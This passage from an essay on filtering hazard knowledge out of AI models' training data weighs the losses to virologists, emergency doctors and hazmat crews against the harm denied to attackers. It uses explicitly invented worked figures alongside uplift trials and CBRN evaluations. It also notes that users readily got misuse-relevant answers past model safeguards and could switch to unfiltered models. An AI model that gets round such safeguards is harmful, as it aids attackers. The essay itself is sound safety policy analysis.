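That figure may be too high. The journalist Peter Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a study cited by Ma and colleagues, experienced programmers using early-2025 tools believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 20% slower.

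A filtered model would still save scientists most of the time that an unfiltered one does. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. A filtered model can do much of this work because the scientist supplies the text. If a tenth of the seven hours a virologist saves each week depended on knowledge that the filter had removed, the virologist would lose about 40 minutes a week, or roughly 30 hours over a working year.

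Experts also have time to check a model's answers. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking. An emergency doctor whose patient has stopped breathing doesn't have time to check.

The strongest evidence against the claim is that a narrow filter would remove material that experts use more than frontline responders do. Under the scheme that Marshall and colleagues propose, everyone could still ask about symptoms, vaccines, treatments, diagnostic tests and protective equipment, which covers most of what a nurse or paramedic needs to know about an infection. Developers would remove details of how viruses escape the immune system and how to judge whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic, subjects that vaccine designers and outbreak forecasters work on but ambulance crews don't. A narrow filter on cyberattacks would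 likewise hurt malware analysts most.

However, experts can more easily repair such losses. An HIV laboratory could cheaply retrain a filtered protein model, and a university virologist would have a good chance of passing vetting. A volunteer fire crew is unlikely to retrain a model or pass vetting.

### A worked comparison

The numbers below are invented. They apply to a broad filter that removes text on recognition and treatment as well as specialist methods. "In time" means by the end of the day for the virologist and within minutes for the other two.

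| | Virologist | Rural emergency doctor | Volunteer hazmat crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need hazard knowledge, per year | 300 | 1 | 0.2 (one in five years) |
| Right answer in time with an unfiltered model | 95% | 70% | 75% |
| Right answer in time with a filtered model and the best substitute | 90% | 45% | 65% |
| Loss per question, in percentage points | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Right answers lost per year | 15 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

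The doctor loses the most per question because a poison centre helps only if the doctor suspects poison and someone answers the phone. The crew loses less because the Emergency Response Guidebook covers marked tanks and gives safe default distances for unknown loads. Both lose more than the virologist, so the claim holds on this measure.

The order changes if the measure is right answers lost per year. The virologist then loses 60 times as many as the doctor, because virologists ask about viruses far more often.

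But the virologist loses much less from each missing answer. Suppose finding it another way takes two hours, which comes to 30 hours a year and matches the earlier estimate. Suppose also that one in 100 answers lost by the doctor or the crew leads to a death, and that the person who dies would have lived another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours. Each lost answer then means an average loss of 3,500 hours of life. Comparing this with the virologist's two hours of work is crude, but it shows how much the stakes matter.

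A narrow filter would keep the text on recognition, treatment and protection. Suppose the doctor's chance of answering correctly then rises to 69% and the crew's to 74%, while the virologist's stays at 90%.

| Measure | Filter | Virologist | Rural emergency doctor | Volunteer hazmat crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per question, in percentage points | Broad | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| | Narrow | 5 | 1 | 1 |
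| Hours lost per year | Broad | 30 (work) | 880 (life) | 70 (life) |
| | Narrow | 30 (work) | 35 (life) | 7 (life) |

Who loses more therefore depends on how broad the filter is. With a broad filter, the doctor and the crew lose more than the virologist on both measures. With a narrow one, the virologist loses the most per question, and the doctor loses only slightly more hours than the virologist. If a virologist's delay held up a vaccine, the narrow filter could cause more deaths by delaying the virologist than by delaying the doctor.

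The ranking also depends on whether frontline responders would have asked a model. A doctor who never asks gets the same result with either kind of model. With the broad filter, doctors lose less per question on average than virologists if fewer than one doctor in five would have consulted a model, because a fifth of 25 points is 5. For the crew, the threshold is one in two. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, some physicians didn't use the AI model even though the researchers had given it to them for the task. Volunteer crews have so little practice that they could easily fall below their threshold.

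Vetted access would instead leave the doctor with the larger loss. A virologist with access to an unfiltered model loses nothing per question, while the doctor loses one point even with a narrow filter.

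## Whether substitutes that serve defenders also serve attackers

Developers filter hazard knowledge out of models to keep it from attackers, but defenders lose access to it too. An attacker who gets nothing useful from a filtered model can, like a defender, turn to a textbook, a search engine or another model. If these substitutes work as well for attackers as for defenders, filtering may achieve very little.

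### The argument that filtering gains little

1. A filtered model lacks some hazard knowledge, so anyone who wants it has to look elsewhere.
2. Public sources either replace what the model lacks or they don't.
3. If they do, they replace it for attackers too, and filtering averts little harm.
4. If they don't, defenders go without the knowledge as well, and filtering costs them protection.
5. Either way, the benefit of filtering is small.

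Step 3 relies on the idea of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues that people assessing an open-weight model should ask how much risk it adds beyond what already exists, including the internet. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds none. The paper cites two early studies in which language models didn't give people significantly better access to information for a biological attack than the internet did. It also suggests that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

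Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, however. If public sources are inadequate for both defenders and attackers, filtering hinders both. The net benefit of filtering is small only if these two effects roughly cancel, and the argument includes no reason to think they do.

### A balance with two worked cases

The two effects can be written as a simple balance:

net benefit = H × (1 − a) − P × (1 − d).

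If the model were their only source of the removed knowledge, attackers would do harm H with it and defenders would get protection P from it. Substitutes replace a fraction a of the knowledge's value to attackers and a fraction d of its value to defenders.

The numbers below are invented. Harm and protection are measured in expected deaths a year, so a one-in-500 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people counts as 200.

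| | Narrow filter on methods for producing viruses | Broad filter on poisons, including their treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the knowledge could enable (H) | 200 | 50 |
| Share that substitutes replace for attackers (a) | 50% | 90% |
| Harm averted | 100 | 5 |
| Protection the knowledge could give (P) | 40 | 100 |
| Share that substitutes replace for defenders (d) | 80% | 60% |
| Protection lost | 8 | 40 |
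| Net benefit | +92 | −35 |

The narrow filter is worthwhile because virologists can consult colleagues and journals, while an attacker working alone cannot easily replace practical advice. It would remain worthwhile until substitutes replaced 96% of what attackers had lost. The broad filter is not worthwhile because a patient attacker can find most of the chemistry in a library, but an emergency doctor has no time to search one.

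If substitutes served both sides equally well, a and d would both equal s, and the balance would become (1 − s) × (H − P). The argument is right that better substitutes would then shrink the benefit, but they could not turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. With 90% replacement on both sides, the narrow filter would still save 16 lives a year, and the broad one would still cause five extra deaths.

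Estimates of the stakes come mostly from expert judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is equivalent to 1,200 expected deaths a year. A filter that removed a tenth of the increase would avert 120 of them, even after allowing for books and search engines, which the experts could already consider in their estimates.

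These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts worry that uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on skill make it hard to measure how much AI adds, or even to set a baseline.

### How the two sides differ

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. It considers whether each side would get the knowledge anyway and whether it could use it. The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it. Filtering hazard knowledge out of a model likewise matters mainly for attackers in this middle range, because a state weapons programme has its own experts and a complete beginner may be unable to use what a model explains.

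Credentials and institutions favour defenders. A doctor can ring a poison centre, which will explain how to treat a poisoning but has no reason to explain how to make the poison. Hospitals can also apply for vetted access, although the checks exclude many genuine defenders and still admit some attackers. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though he died before any trial.

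The need for secrecy also makes it harder for attackers to get help. A laboratory scientist whose experiment fails can ask a colleague or the supplier, but an attacker risks exposure by asking. A private conversation with a model is therefore more useful to an attacker than to a defender who could ask a person instead, especially if the model is open-weight and runs offline, because nobody else can see the questions.

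Defenders and attackers often need different knowledge. To treat nerve-agent poisoning, a doctor has to recognise the symptoms and know the dose of atropine, but doesn't need to know how to make the agent. A narrow filter can remove knowledge of production and leave knowledge of treatment. Vaccine designers share more of the knowledge attackers need, and in software the two sides need nearly the same knowledge.

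Defenders also gain more from hazard knowledge when they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, although PHP's developers left one known flaw unfixed for two years. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine, so publishing more about how to make a dangerous virus may do little to protect people. The case for filtering is therefore stronger in biology than in software.

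Slow substitutes help attackers much more than defenders, because attackers can plan for months. A book that takes a week to arrive may replace a model almost completely for an attacker, but it is useless to a doctor whose patient has stopped breathing. Attackers also choose the hazard, so they know what to look up, whereas the doctors in Goiânia had to work out that they were facing radiation before any book or telephone number could help them.

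Whether a substitute helps defenders or attackers more depends partly on who has the skill to use it. A toxicologist gets more out of a medical journal than an untrained attacker does, but a trained chemist who wants to harm people gets more out of a chemistry textbook than a volunteer firefighter does. Filtering therefore looks best when the attackers are novices and the defenders are specialists, and worst when it is the other way round.

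### Novices in a laboratory, with and without AI models

The most direct evidence on attackers' substitutes comes from a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. The tasks used a harmless virus and together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

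All participants could use the internet. Half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. The researchers gave no technical instruction, blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. These restrictions resemble the isolation of an attacker who has to work in secret.

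| Result | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. The gain in growing cells was statistically significant only among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Across the four main tasks, a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

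The models often gave wrong answers about which materials and DNA fragments to use, so they helped participants least with those choices. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. For manual skills, a video of someone doing the work may teach more than text, and filtering a language model does not affect access to such videos.

The trial leaves open whether models made a difference. Experts and forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models and 12% of the others would complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight disadvantage, to 2.62.

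The trial is an imperfect test of filtering. It compared access to models with no access, but a filtered model would still explain ordinary laboratory technique, so filtering would probably remove only part of the models' benefit. The researchers also supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may help novices more.

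### Work at a computer and work with a search tool

Models helped much more when the whole task was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that considers both studies, suggests that models may add much more to digital analysis than to physical laboratory work.

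The internet seems to replace much of what a model offers for laboratory work but far less of what it offers for analysis. The 4.16 figure covers everything a model contributes, including reasoning that a filter would not remove.

The share also seems to vary by type of weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts planned hypothetical attacks using either an unreleased model or a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. The researchers counted a gain only if it was statistically clear, large enough to matter, and present both when people started with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Nobody tried to carry out any plan, so the scores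 are experts' estimates. Amazon then strengthened the model's safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the threshold.

A filter on radiological text might therefore prevent more harm than the laboratory trial suggests. But the doctors in Goiânia also needed knowledge of radiation, so the filter would have to separate text that helps people recognise an injury from text that helps them plan an attack.

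O'Brien and colleagues remark that a filtered model working from hazardous text found by a search tool probably gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. This argument is most convincing for a skilled attacker with months to read. It is less convincing for novices, since those in the study by Zhang and colleagues had the internet and still did far worse without models. It doesn't hold for an emergency doctor, who needs the model because there is no time to read the search results.

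Another model may be a better substitute than a search engine. Marshall and colleagues found that at least one of the 52 public models they tested answered most of the biology questions they think developers should restrict. They didn't check whether the answers were correct or useful, so the result is an upper limit on access and doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain.

### Replies from opponents and supporters of filtering

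Opponents of filtering can use that finding to argue that a developer achieves little by filtering alone. Suppose, in the narrow case above, that a rival releases an equally capable unfiltered model. Attackers can switch to it freely, so substitutes might now replace 98% of what they lost, and the filter would prevent only four deaths. Many defenders can't switch, because their hospital or laboratory allows only approved tools. If substitutes replaced 85% of what defenders lost, the filter would cause six deaths, and a net gain of 92 lives would become a net loss of two.

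Shevlane and Dafoe respond to a similar argument about publishing research, that somebody else will soon publish it anyway. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If all developers adopted the common boundary that Marshall and colleagues propose, an attacker would gain nothing by switching to another model. This works only if nearly every leading developer takes part, including those in other countries.

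Opponents also argue that a lack of materials, equipment or hands-on skill stops more attackers than a lack of information does. The laboratory trial supports this, since most participants failed with or without models, even though they were given the equipment. If opponents are right, controls on dangerous materials may prevent more harm than filtering does, and they still let doctors read about treatment. But the two can work together, and if a model gets an attacker past the early steps, the remaining controls become more important.

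Supporters reply that public information can still be hard to use. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* responds to the objection that a terrorist could find everything on Google Scholar. It proposes measuring capability by the time and resources an attack requires, instead of treating it as something people either have or lack. An attacker who needs a year instead of a month may give up, make a mistake or attract police attention. However, defenders also need more time and resources when information is hard to use, and a patient can die during a delay that would only discourage an attacker.

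Refusals alone may not hinder attackers much. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Supporters of removing the most dangerous material from training data can argue that it provides a second layer of protection when refusals fail.

The two sides also disagree about how much evidence a developer needs before filtering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the laboratory trial's results and one another's forecasts. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), says several people lowered their estimates somewhat. The co-author still advises companies to develop safeguards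 before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because safeguards take months to build.

The same essay accepts waiting for trial results only where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A developer can't do that with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and has to decide on filtering before training begins. If a filter turns out to be too broad, the developer can later release a better model or the missing documents, but it can't take back knowledge it has released. This is a good reason to filter the narrow set of methods that few defenders need urgently, but a much weaker reason to filter text on recognition and treatment, because some patients would die before the developer corrected the mistake.
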